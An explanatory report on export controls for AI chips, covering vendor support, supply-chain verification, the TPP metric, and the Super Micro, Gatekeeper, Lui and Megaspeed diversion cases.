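# Vendor support, supply-chain controls and the trustworthiness of AI compute

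## Trust in AI chips and the path from maker to user

AI compute is the hardware that developers use to train and run AI models: the chips, the servers that hold them and the data centres that house the servers. Most of the argument over it concerns graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications in parallel, and above all those of Nvidia, an American company that designs GPUs but has others manufacture them. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the fastest GPUs to China, and some buyers evade the requirement. The same model of chip can therefore reach users by different routes. Some buyers get it from an authorised seller, with a warranty, updates and technical support, while others get it through a chain of resellers and have no one to contact when it breaks.

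People disagree about how much that difference matters, and even about its direction. A vendor (the company that designs or sells the hardware and supplies its software, such as Nvidia for chips or Super Micro for servers) can fix faults and security holes for as long as it stays involved. But staying involved usually means keeping some kind of access to a machine that someone else now owns.

### Who has to trust the hardware, and for what

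The user of a chip, such as a company training a language model, needs it to compute correctly, to be available when the work is due and to keep the user's data and model weights secret. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. On the product page for its H100, a data-centre GPU announced in 2022, Nvidia advertises "confidential computing", a mode in which the hardware isolates a customer's entire workload while it runs. This gives a user who rents the chip some protection against the company that owns it.

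An exporting government wants to know where a chip is and who is using it. To the US government, an H100 in a Chinese weapons laboratory is a failure even if it computes correctly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, justified its first chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), by citing China's strategy of fusing military and civilian development. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) listed more specific concerns, namely military planning, autonomous weapons systems, and the design and testing of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Diversion is the transfer of controlled hardware to an unauthorised user or country.

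A foreign buyer also needs assurance that neither the vendor nor the vendor's government can read its data or interfere with its machines. A state-owned telecoms company in Asia has to consider this risk, though an American bank running H100s in Ohio may never think about it.

These demands can conflict. The clearest example is the kill switch, which lets someone other than the user disable a device. A government that has lost track of a chip could use one to disable the chip without having to recover it. A foreign buyer has reason to fear the switch, since nobody can know which future dispute might lead someone to use it. For ordinary users with no stake in export policy, it adds another way for the machine to fail.

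In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that controls such as kill switches should not be built into chips because any such control is a single point of failure that whoever discovers it could exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency designed to allow government access, and in which researchers soon found flaws that allowed tampering. Nvidia also denies that its chips contain backdoors, which are undisclosed ways into a device that bypass its normal access controls. The company has a financial interest in this position, since it would lose foreign sales if buyers came to expect a hidden switch, but its point about attackers holds regardless. The denial is harder to assess because a buyer cannot verify it from the post alone.

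In the same post, Nvidia defends diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reporting and patching on customers' machines, provided they happen "with the user's knowledge and consent". That condition is less reassuring to a buyer who doesn't trust Nvidia to describe its updates honestly.

### The route of one chip

Nvidia designs the H100, and at this stage it knows the chip's design in detail but not where each chip will end up. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), then manufactures it. According to Nvidia's architecture paper, the H100 is made with a TSMC process customised for Nvidia and has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. TSMC has records of who ordered the chips and how many it made, but it ordinarily has no reason to know who will buy them.

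Foundries do have to check who designed a chip, because a Chinese company could obtain advanced chips by designing its own and having a foreign factory make them. In *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its standing guidance for exporters, BIS lists as a warning sign an order on behalf of a company with its head office in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. An H100 would comfortably exceed that transistor limit. BIS also explains how to estimate the transistor count, by multiplying the transistor density of the manufacturing process by the area of the chip.

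After fabrication at the foundry, a chip is packaged and tested, often at a specialist firm, and then assembled onto a board. Nvidia supplies the more powerful version of the H100 on baseboards that carry four or eight GPUs, and partner companies build these into servers. Nvidia also sells its own complete servers, called DGX. The server maker can match the serial numbers of boards to those of finished machines, and it knows who its customer is. Nvidia knows the server maker, but it loses track of the individual chip after that first sale unless the server maker passes on the name of the next buyer.

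Many servers then go to a distributor or reseller, and this is where it is easiest to lose track of them. The distributor has an invoice and a delivery address, but the address may belong to the user, to another reseller, or to a freight company that will send the servers on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists a freight forwarder as final destination among its warning signs, along with any order in which the "ultimate owner or user of the items is uncertain". In its 2025 guidance, BIS suggests that sellers ask each customer whether it will use the hardware itself, keep it in stock, resell it (and to whom) or rent it out. Customers may not answer honestly, so BIS also recommends a written declaration from the data centre that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers, and a visit by the supplier or an independent auditor to confirm it.

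The next holder might be a cloud company, perhaps a neocloud (one that mainly rents out AI chips). It knows exactly where each server is and has the contracts, account details and bills. Companies further up the chain usually have none of this information.

The last party in the chain is the tenant, who rents time on the chip over a network, an arrangement called remote access. The cloud company can see the name on the account and how much computing the tenant buys, but it may see little of what the tenant computes. Confidential computing, which benefits honest users, makes that work even more private. The tenant can also be a subsidiary or be working for somebody else. At this point, the people who know where the chip came from and those who know what it is doing are in different companies, several contracts apart, and often in different countries.

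### What vendor support consists of

Vendor support is the main reason for any of these companies to stay in touch with the buyer after the sale. It includes several services, and the owner depends on the vendor's continuing consent more for some than for others.

| Service | What the vendor supplies | What happens if the vendor stops |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Diagnosis and mending of faulty boards and servers | Other technicians can attempt the work |
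| Replacement parts | New boards, power supplies, cooling parts | Owners turn to existing stock and used machines |
| Software | Drivers, libraries, subscription tools | Installed copies mostly keep working; new versions and fixes end |
| Firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device | New versions that correct faults | The installed version keeps running, flaws included |
| Engineering help | Staff who know the design | The help ends at once |
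| Monitoring | Collection and analysis of telemetry, the operating data that a machine reports | The vendor's service ends; the owner can still use local tools |

A machine keeps working after its vendor withdraws support, but it gradually becomes outdated. How soon the owner notices depends on the contract. According to the H100 datasheet, Nvidia includes a five-year software subscription with enterprise support in the version of the chip for mainstream servers, and sells it separately for the more powerful version.

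Export law ties support to the way a chip was acquired. A customer's refusal of routine installation, training or maintenance is one of the oldest warning signs on the Bureau of Industry and Security's list, presumably because someone who plans to ship a machine elsewhere does not want an engineer to find it missing. If a vendor is asked to service, install or upgrade a controlled item and has reason to doubt that anyone obtained the necessary licence, it must settle the doubt before doing the work or risk committing a violation itself. The same applies when a third party has altered the item for a more advanced use. As a result, a lawful owner who prefers to do its own maintenance can look like a smuggler. The rules also mean that a buyer of a smuggled chip cannot safely ask the vendor for help.

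### The export-control terms

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules for commercial goods that also have military uses. A licence under these rules permits a particular transaction. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval for some destinations and a presumption of denial for others. A licence is almost impossible to get under a presumption of denial.

US export rules continue to apply to goods after they leave the United States. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and it can need a US licence even when no American takes part. An in-country transfer is a change of user or of use within one foreign country, so a server can need a licence even if it is not moved.

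Whether a seller has broken the rules often depends on what the seller knew, and the regulations define knowledge more broadly than people usually do. According to the definition reproduced by NYU Compliance and Enforcement, a law-school blog, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists, and officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts. The definition is meant to cover wilful blindness, such as that of a salesman who suspects that the servers are going to China and deliberately avoids asking.

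A red flag is a circumstance that should make a seller suspicious. Without one, a seller may take the customer's word for where the goods are going and has no general duty to verify it. If a red flag appears, the seller must inquire, and the sale can go ahead if the customer has a good explanation. Otherwise, the seller must either decline the sale or submit the facts to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS also warns companies against "self-blinding", for example by instructing sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the final destination. Its 2025 guidance adds red flags specific to AI chips, including a buyer who never received such chips before October 2022, a company with almost no online presence, and a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its users are not Chinese companies. The first of these would also fit any honest company that entered the business after 2022.

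Most licence requirements depend on the product and its destination, but an end-use control depends on what the recipient will do with the product. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg point out in *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* that such controls can require a licence for goods that would otherwise not need one. For example, a seller of AI chips needs a licence if it knows that a cloud company will use them to train a model for a Chinese customer and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

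The Entity List names organisations to which nobody may send US-controlled goods without a licence. BIS can add a foreign company for acting against American security interests even if it has broken no rule. A listed company can reappear under another name, so sellers must also watch for new customers that share senior managers with a listed company or order a product that the supplier once designed for one.

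### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

BIS decides which chips count as advanced mainly by a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) contains the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula has a factor of 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. A datasheet figure in trillions of operations per second already includes that factor, so it only needs to be multiplied by the bit length (the size of the input numbers).

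For the H100 there is one complication. Nvidia gives a peak of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the more powerful version, but with "sparsity", a technique that gains speed by skipping zeros. BIS counts only dense calculation, in which the chip skips nothing, and for that the figure is half as large:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

An H100's TPP is more than three times the control threshold of 4,800. With 16-bit numbers, the chip runs at half the speed on inputs twice as long, so its TPP is the same. With 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation, it performs 67 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of only 4,288. That is below the threshold, but a maker cannot choose the lower figure because the rule uses the highest.

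A second measure, performance density, catches smaller chips. It is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. BIS applies its strictest controls to any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The H100's density is about 19. Neither measure accounts for memory. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review (2026) give the same TPP for the H100 and its successor, the H200, which has considerably more memory.

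### The controls from 2022 to early 2025

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for exports to China of advanced chips and computers containing them, and restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories. A year later it replaced its original technical criteria with TPP and performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to many other countries, but not most American allies, and to companies with a parent in China or Macau, wherever they took delivery. In January 2025 BIS issued two more rules. The first required foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The compliance date for the resulting worldwide licence requirement was 31 January, as BIS confirmed in the Federal Register (2025). The second, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a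 tiered worldwide licensing system and controlled the weights of certain AI models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Trump administration declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and later rescinded most of it.

### Three claims about what makes compute trustworthy

Vendor-centred security is the position that compute is trustworthy only if its owner bought it through authorised channels and its vendor services, updates and monitors it. One argument for this position is that researchers find flaws in processors years after the sale, and the company that designed a processor is best placed to correct them. Spectre and Meltdown, for example, are weaknesses in ordinary computer processors that became public in 2018. A chip from an unknown reseller may also contain altered parts or firmware that the buyer cannot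 detect by looking. Governments have a separate reason to like the arrangement, because customers who need service have to keep telling the vendor who and where they are.

People often confuse two kinds of open-market argument. One, the wide-sale claim, is that selling chips broadly, with support, is safer than restricting them. Its defenders expect refused buyers to turn to smugglers or other makers, and in either case the American vendor loses track of them. This argument is as old as the controls. In a comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's prediction that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage and meant to keep the controls as focused as it could. The claim depends on how good the substitutes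 are and how much a vendor learns about the customers it supports, both of which may vary from case to case.

The independence claim is that users should be able to repair, audit and replace their hardware without the vendor. A vendor can go bankrupt, raise its prices, or receive an order from its government to stop serving a country. The channel that delivers security fixes could also deliver harmful code, and an owner who cannot inspect the firmware has to trust the vendor not to send any. On this view, the remedy is spare parts, documentation, outside auditors and a second supplier.

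A foreign cloud company might well want both a steady supply of American chips and the means to do without American vendors. But a customer's continuing dependence on the vendor is a safeguard according to the wide-sale claim and the risk according to the independence claim. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in the wide-sale claim but not in the independence claim.

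## The Super Micro prosecution

Super Micro Computer (also written Supermicro) is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Nvidia usually loses track of a chip once a server maker has bought it, so the export controls depend a good deal on whether the server maker's staff find out who the next buyer is. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged two Super Micro managers and a contractor with conspiring to hide the real buyers from the company's compliance team and the US government.

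The best known of the three is Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro in 1993 with its chief executive, Charles Liang, and Liang's wife. Liaw ran business development and sat on the board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the company's Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors describe as a "fixer".

### What prosecutors allege

According to *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the U.S. Department of Justice press release that announced the case, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1.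 A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips and the newer, faster B200, and nobody involved had a licence to send them to China.

Prosecutors did not name the buyer or its customers in that announcement. Press reports identify Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the servers passed through a Thai company to the Chinese internet group Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

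Company-1 paid Super Micro $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025, a figure that most coverage gives as the value of the diverted servers. The department gives a figure for diversion only for the weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of American-assembled servers allegedly went to China. Prosecutors evidently believe that much of the rest followed, but the release gives no figure for it. The number of machines is even less clear. An FBI official quoted in the release mentions "hundreds of servers", while according to the department the defendants set out thousands of dummies in place of the missing ones.

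Nobody has suggested that the servers were faulty. Their maker sold them new and directly, so whoever received them in China probably got hardware that computed correctly, even if Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems. Vendor-centred security starts from purchase through an authorised channel, and the first sale met that condition. The US government's kind of trust depends on where the machine goes next, and that trust failed. If the charges are true, it failed because people inside the authorised channel wanted the sale.

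### Where each case stands

No jury has yet heard evidence against any of the three men. The conviction that newspapers reported in October 2026 was a guilty plea, which Sun entered in Manhattan on 8 October under a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). He admitted four counts, which the Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The March indictment contained only the first three, so prosecutors must have added the obstruction charge later. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

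Sun's guilty plea makes the government's basic account much harder to dismiss, because one of the people involved now accepts that it happened, but it does not establish what Liaw knew. Neither side has disclosed whether Sun agreed to testify. If he does testify, Liaw's lawyers can point out that he has reasons to please the prosecution while he awaits sentencing.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is free on a $5 million bond. His trial was postponed from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer told the court in June that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, a demand for evidence from the jurors who decide whether to bring charges. The lawyer argued that the company's response might contain documents useful to the defence, according to Rubenfeld's *Supermicro co-founder's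 US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026). Chang has not appeared in court, and the US authorities consider him a fugitive.

Super Micro itself is not a defendant. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company said the alleged conduct breached its policies and described its compliance programme as "robust". It put Liaw and Chang on leave and dismissed Sun, and Liaw later resigned from the board. Its independent directors then hired a law firm and a consultancy to investigate. In August the company announced that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. That statement does not cover Liaw, who had already left.

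On 13 November 2026 Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry disclosed that it was also investigating Super Micro, as part of an inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases, and complained of limited cooperation. The company replied that it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

In the summer of 2026, in a parallel investigation, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over sales of Super Micro servers to China. According to Focus Taiwan, they include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, who shares the surname Chang with the Super Micro manager charged in New York but is a different person. The other defendants include two Super Micro sales managers, the head of one of its distributors, a project manager at a company that rents out data-centre space, and the head of a customs-clearance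 firm. These too are allegations, but if prosecutors can prove them, people at nearly every stage between the chip's designer and the border were willing to help, and each company's checks on the next would have offered little protection.

### Why the checks failed

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the fullest summary of the indictment, describes a compliance team that became suspicious and, as Company-1's orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang then worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to control what the auditors could see. A compliance officer who stops a large order is in a weak position when a founder of the company wants it to go ahead. These allegations suggest a worse problem than the one described by a commentator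 quoted by Fortune (2026) in May, who called the scheme sophisticated and thought that the compliance function had apparently not detected it.

Super Micro had three layers of checks, and prosecutors say the defendants got through each of them. The first was paperwork. A customer's declaration about who will use the servers helps against someone who is careless or reluctant to lie in writing, but it shows only what someone was willing to sign. The sellers' own managers allegedly helped the buyer prepare false records and produce false leases, which made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

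Inspection was supposed to catch false paperwork. When Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China. One auditor seems not to have seen even the replicas. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports from the indictment that he was away from the site, enjoying entertainment at Company-1's expense, and that Sun gave him photographs and videos of the replicas.

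The third layer was the serial number, which ties each machine to a particular sale. In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that delivered hardware is still where it is allowed to be. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, then put them on some of the same dummies and their boxes. A surveillance camera recorded the brokers doing this. Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer during the visit, according to the indictment.

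All three checks rely on something that normally accompanies the chip but that a determined person can separate from it. A declaration is never attached to the chip, a sticker can be moved from one box to another, and a visitor cannot tell from a server's metal case whether there is a GPU inside. An inspector who insisted on switching on a few machines at random would have quickly discovered the replicas, since they did not work. But this is slow and awkward in a warehouse with thousands of boxes and perhaps no suitable power supply, which may be why inspectors have tended to rely on visual checks. Cryptographic checks, in which the chip itself signs a statement of its identity, are meant to test the chip directly.

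The inspections also came too late to prevent the loss. The $510 million of servers left in April and May of 2025, about three months before Super Micro's audit and about seven months before the government's visit. Even a perfect inspection could only have discovered that they were gone, though catching the gap early would at least have stopped further orders.

BIS has few people for such work. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, noted that the bureau had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. One officer cannot visit many warehouses or return to them unannounced. In practice the government has to rely on sellers to do most of the checking, and in this case some of the sellers are accused of helping to evade the controls.

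### The argument over red flags

The case raises the question of whether anyone should have stopped the sales earlier. US officials say the Bangkok company did not have the data-centre capacity to run what it ordered. Nvidia replies that a start-up's growth plan is not a red flag.

Nvidia has a point that new cloud companies often order chips before their buildings are finished. Chip deliveries and construction both take a long time, and a company that waits for one before ordering the other will fall behind its competitors. A rule that treated every such order as suspicious would catch many honest firms.

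The size of these orders makes the reply less convincing. A purchase order in the Lui case, described below, lists an H100 server at about $280,000, so $2.5 billion would buy roughly 9,000 of them. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so together they would need some 90 megawatts before any cooling. Company-1 also bought B200 servers, which cost more and use more power each, so the number of servers was probably smaller, but the total demand for power would still be in the tens of megawatts. A site of that size needs a large grid connection, and officials or the seller could have asked the electricity supplier whether the young company had one under construction.

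A red flag at first requires only that the seller ask questions, so Nvidia's reply also makes it sound more drastic than it is. An ambitious growth plan might well be a good answer, if someone checks it. Super Micro's compliance team apparently thought the orders called for questions, because it put them on hold. Whoever forged the leases must have expected someone to ask about capacity.

None of this shows that Nvidia broke a rule. Super Micro sold to Company-1, and the existence of warning signs doesn't establish how much Nvidia knew about that buyer.

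### Operation Gatekeeper and the Lui indictment

Two smaller cases suggest that smugglers don't need a co-founder's help. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation based in Texas. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company had already pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said that Hsu and his company exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Others in the network allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently nonexistent company and misdescribed the goods on the shipping papers. These labels disguised real GPUs as ordinary parts, whereas the Super Micro case involved using real serial numbers to pass off worthless boxes as servers. The authorities seized over $50 million in hardware and cash, so some of the chips never arrived.

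The second case began on 1 October 2026, when federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small computer company near Los Angeles called Earthmade. He faces three counts concerning export controls, smuggling and money laundering. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official says Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers* dates the sales to 2023 and 2024. Like Liaw in March, Lui has been charged, but no plea or verdict has been reported.

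The details in the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) show how little a shipping document can prove. Lui allegedly gave manufacturers papers naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where this hardware could go without a licence, and then used freight forwarders to send it on to China. One order was for 27 servers with H100s, priced at about $7.6 million. The packing list recorded a shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, which seems to have been accurate. Soon afterwards, according to the indictment, one of Lui's associates emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. In 2024 Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. BIS tells sellers to look out for this sort of arrangement, in which a freight company pays for the servers it is supposed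 to be carrying, but the payments went to Earthmade, and a manufacturer further up the supply chain would not normally have seen them.

The three cases differ in who is accused of lying. In New York, prosecutors accuse people inside the server maker. In California, they accuse a reseller of deceiving the manufacturers. Stronger checks by the vendor might have worked in that situation, starting with a phone call to the supposed user in Kuala Lumpur.

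### How many chips get through

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so estimates of the total have to start from the deals that become public. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security published the best-known estimate, using public evidence that included press reports about individual smuggling networks. It put the number of AI chips smuggled into China during 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The top of that range is more than ten times the bottom, which reflects how little anyone knows and leaves room for almost any view of how well the controls work.

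In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its export controls that spring. This estimate depends on the contracts being genuine and complete.

A third approach is to add up officials' figures from the court cases. The Super Micro, Gatekeeper and Lui cases together involve just under $3 billion of hardware between 2023 and 2025. That total is too high if some of Company-1's servers stayed in Southeast Asia or if some of the Texas shipments failed. It is also too low for smuggling as a whole, because it leaves out every scheme that investigators missed. Given how few inspectors there are, the missed schemes are probably the larger source of error, although no one can show that from the cases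 alone.

Servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025. At the price in the Lui purchase order, and with eight GPUs per server, that is about 14,500 chips, or about 7,000 if the servers cost twice as much, as newer ones might have. So one buyer may have moved, within a few weeks, close to the research institute's lowest estimate for all of 2024. Unless smuggling grew enormously between 2024 and 2025, that lowest estimate looks too low.

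Nvidia maintains that the volume of diverted chips is insignificant, which is fair as a share of its own business. Its revenue was about $130 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and Company-1's purchases from Super Micro, spread over two years, would come to about 1% of that annually. But the controls exist to limit what Chinese developers can do, so the relevant comparison is with the number of chips needed to train a good model. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the export rules of the time. Even on the lower count, the servers that allegedly left in those few weeks of 2025 held more than three times as many chips.

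## Megaspeed and the limits of a supplier's checks

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its affiliates imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. That is just under the Center for a New American Security's median estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. But nobody has proved that any of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Prosecutors have not charged the company, and it says it complies with US export controls.

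Prosecutors in the Super Micro case accuse people inside the seller of defeating its checks, but nobody has accused Nvidia's staff of doing that in connection with Megaspeed. Nvidia looked into Megaspeed, and on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee under oath how far the inquiry got.

### Who has owned Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with ties to state-backed investors. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, the October 2025 investigation that brought Megaspeed to public attention, reports that 7Road split off the business in 2023. Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, was its managing director for the first eight months. According to the Thai newspaper Thairath, 7Road sold the company to a British Virgin Islands firm owned by Megaspeed's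 founder, Huang Le, who appears to be the same person as Alice Huang. Thairath reports that this firm sold it in November 2023 to a Singaporean shell company owned by the businessman Tan Yong Pong.

The second sale came about a month after the United States extended its licence requirement to companies with a Chinese parent. The timing may be a coincidence, but whether a Singapore company could buy these chips without a licence now depended on who owned it.

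In October 2025 The Straits Times tried to find Tan, the sole director. A family member said he was believed to be living in China, and the company's office showed no sign of activity. It is also unclear who was running the business. US officials described Alice Huang as its chief executive when they interviewed her in June 2025, about a year and a half after she had apparently given up her ownership and the title of managing director. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

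Aaron Bartnick, a technology-security official in the Biden administration, told The New York Times that Megaspeed raised "many red flags", including its claims about ownership. Nvidia maintained at the time that Megaspeed was Singaporean, not Chinese. The corporate records are consistent with that, but they don't show how a director with several closed businesses came to control one of the region's largest buyers of AI chips.

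### $4.6 billion or $13.3 billion

The two figures reported for Megaspeed's business measure different things. The lower one, at least $4.6 billion, comes from Bloomberg's review of customs records and covers hardware imported into Malaysia or Indonesia. More than half of the chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell series, the generation after the H100 and H200. According to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, these imports made Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

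The higher figure comes from internal documents that Reuters obtained. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, a repost of the Reuters story, describes 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, including equipment orders, customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), Reuters could not establish how many of the deals went ahead, who the final users were or whether anyone had obtained the necessary licences. The $13.3 billion is therefore the reported total of the contracts, not the value of the chips Megaspeed received, and it could include both a customer's deposit and the order that deposit pays for.

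Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. One records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per system. At that price, each system is probably a whole rack, and the matching prices suggest that the "deposit" covered the full purchase price. If so, Alibaba's subsidiary was in effect financing hardware that Megaspeed would own and rent back to it.

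That arrangement may have been legal, because Chinese companies could often rent advanced chips in other countries until BIS tightened its rules on remote access in November 2026. The documents do not show hardware reaching China.

Megaspeed seems to have bought much of its equipment through other firms. The documents link it to suppliers in Southeast Asia, and Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia's chips typically arrived at data centres already inside computers.

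### Inquiries in three countries

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring picked up signs of possible diversion. That date became public only on 17 November 2026, in a joint statement with the Justice Department, summarised in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The Justice Department later took charge of the criminal investigation.

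In October 2025 Singapore's police confirmed their own investigation into "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", according to a CNBC report reposted by MEXC. Singapore's authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they asked for American help in tracing server shipments. Two people familiar with the case said Washington gave limited cooperation, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a commentary on a conservative website. Police who can take a suspect's passport may still need records from another country to find out where a server went.

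Malaysia's trade ministry found no clear evidence of a violation, according to a second-hand account in Crypto News Navigator. The same account reports the main grounds for suspicion. Megaspeed's imports far exceeded the use that outsiders could identify, and a Chinese company with the same branding had advertised jobs near Shanghai working on restricted Nvidia chips. Neither is strong evidence by itself, because outsiders can only count the data centres they know about, and shared branding doesn't establish that Megaspeed sent the other company anything. But together they are a good reason to count the servers.

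### The Entity List designation

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, among them Apex and Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. BIS will review licence applications for all seven with a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced computing products. That is not a finding that anyone broke the law. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

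Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing had a loophole because BIS had left out Footnote 4, which extends an Entity List restriction to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan. A BIS spokesman disagreed, saying in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* that exports of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed were now unlawful wherever the chips were made. BIS seems to be right about the fastest chips, though a gap may remain for slower ones. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate rule already gives the United States jurisdiction over the fastest chips worldwide.

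### What Nvidia's inspectors saw

Nvidia has a team that vets potential sales, investigates customers and identifies risks, according to Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's account of Huang's opening statement. With Megaspeed, it also investigated shipments after delivery. Servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them, Huang told the senators, so some of what Nvidia wanted to check was still packed. Then Megaspeed began to resist. According to AP's report of the testimony, Huang said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed wanted to keep some of the boxes from being inspected. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a "no-sale" list.

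Boxed servers are hard to check. The replicas in the Super Micro case suggest that a full warehouse is weak evidence of what is in it. Boxed servers are also switched off, so the remote checks that Nvidia now offers don't work on them.

An inspector doesn't have to open every box, though. Suppose that a tenth of the boxes in a large warehouse are empty or contain dummies. If the inspector opens 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one bad box is

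1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

The calculation holds only if the inspector chooses which boxes to open. A customer who chooses them can pass an inspection of almost any size, as long as it has enough real servers to show the inspector. The important facts about Nvidia's visits are therefore how many boxes its staff opened and who chose them.

A refusal isn't proof of diversion, since an honest customer might worry about damage to expensive machines or might have promised its own clients confidentiality. But a supplier that can't complete its count doesn't know how many servers are there, so stopping sales was sensible.

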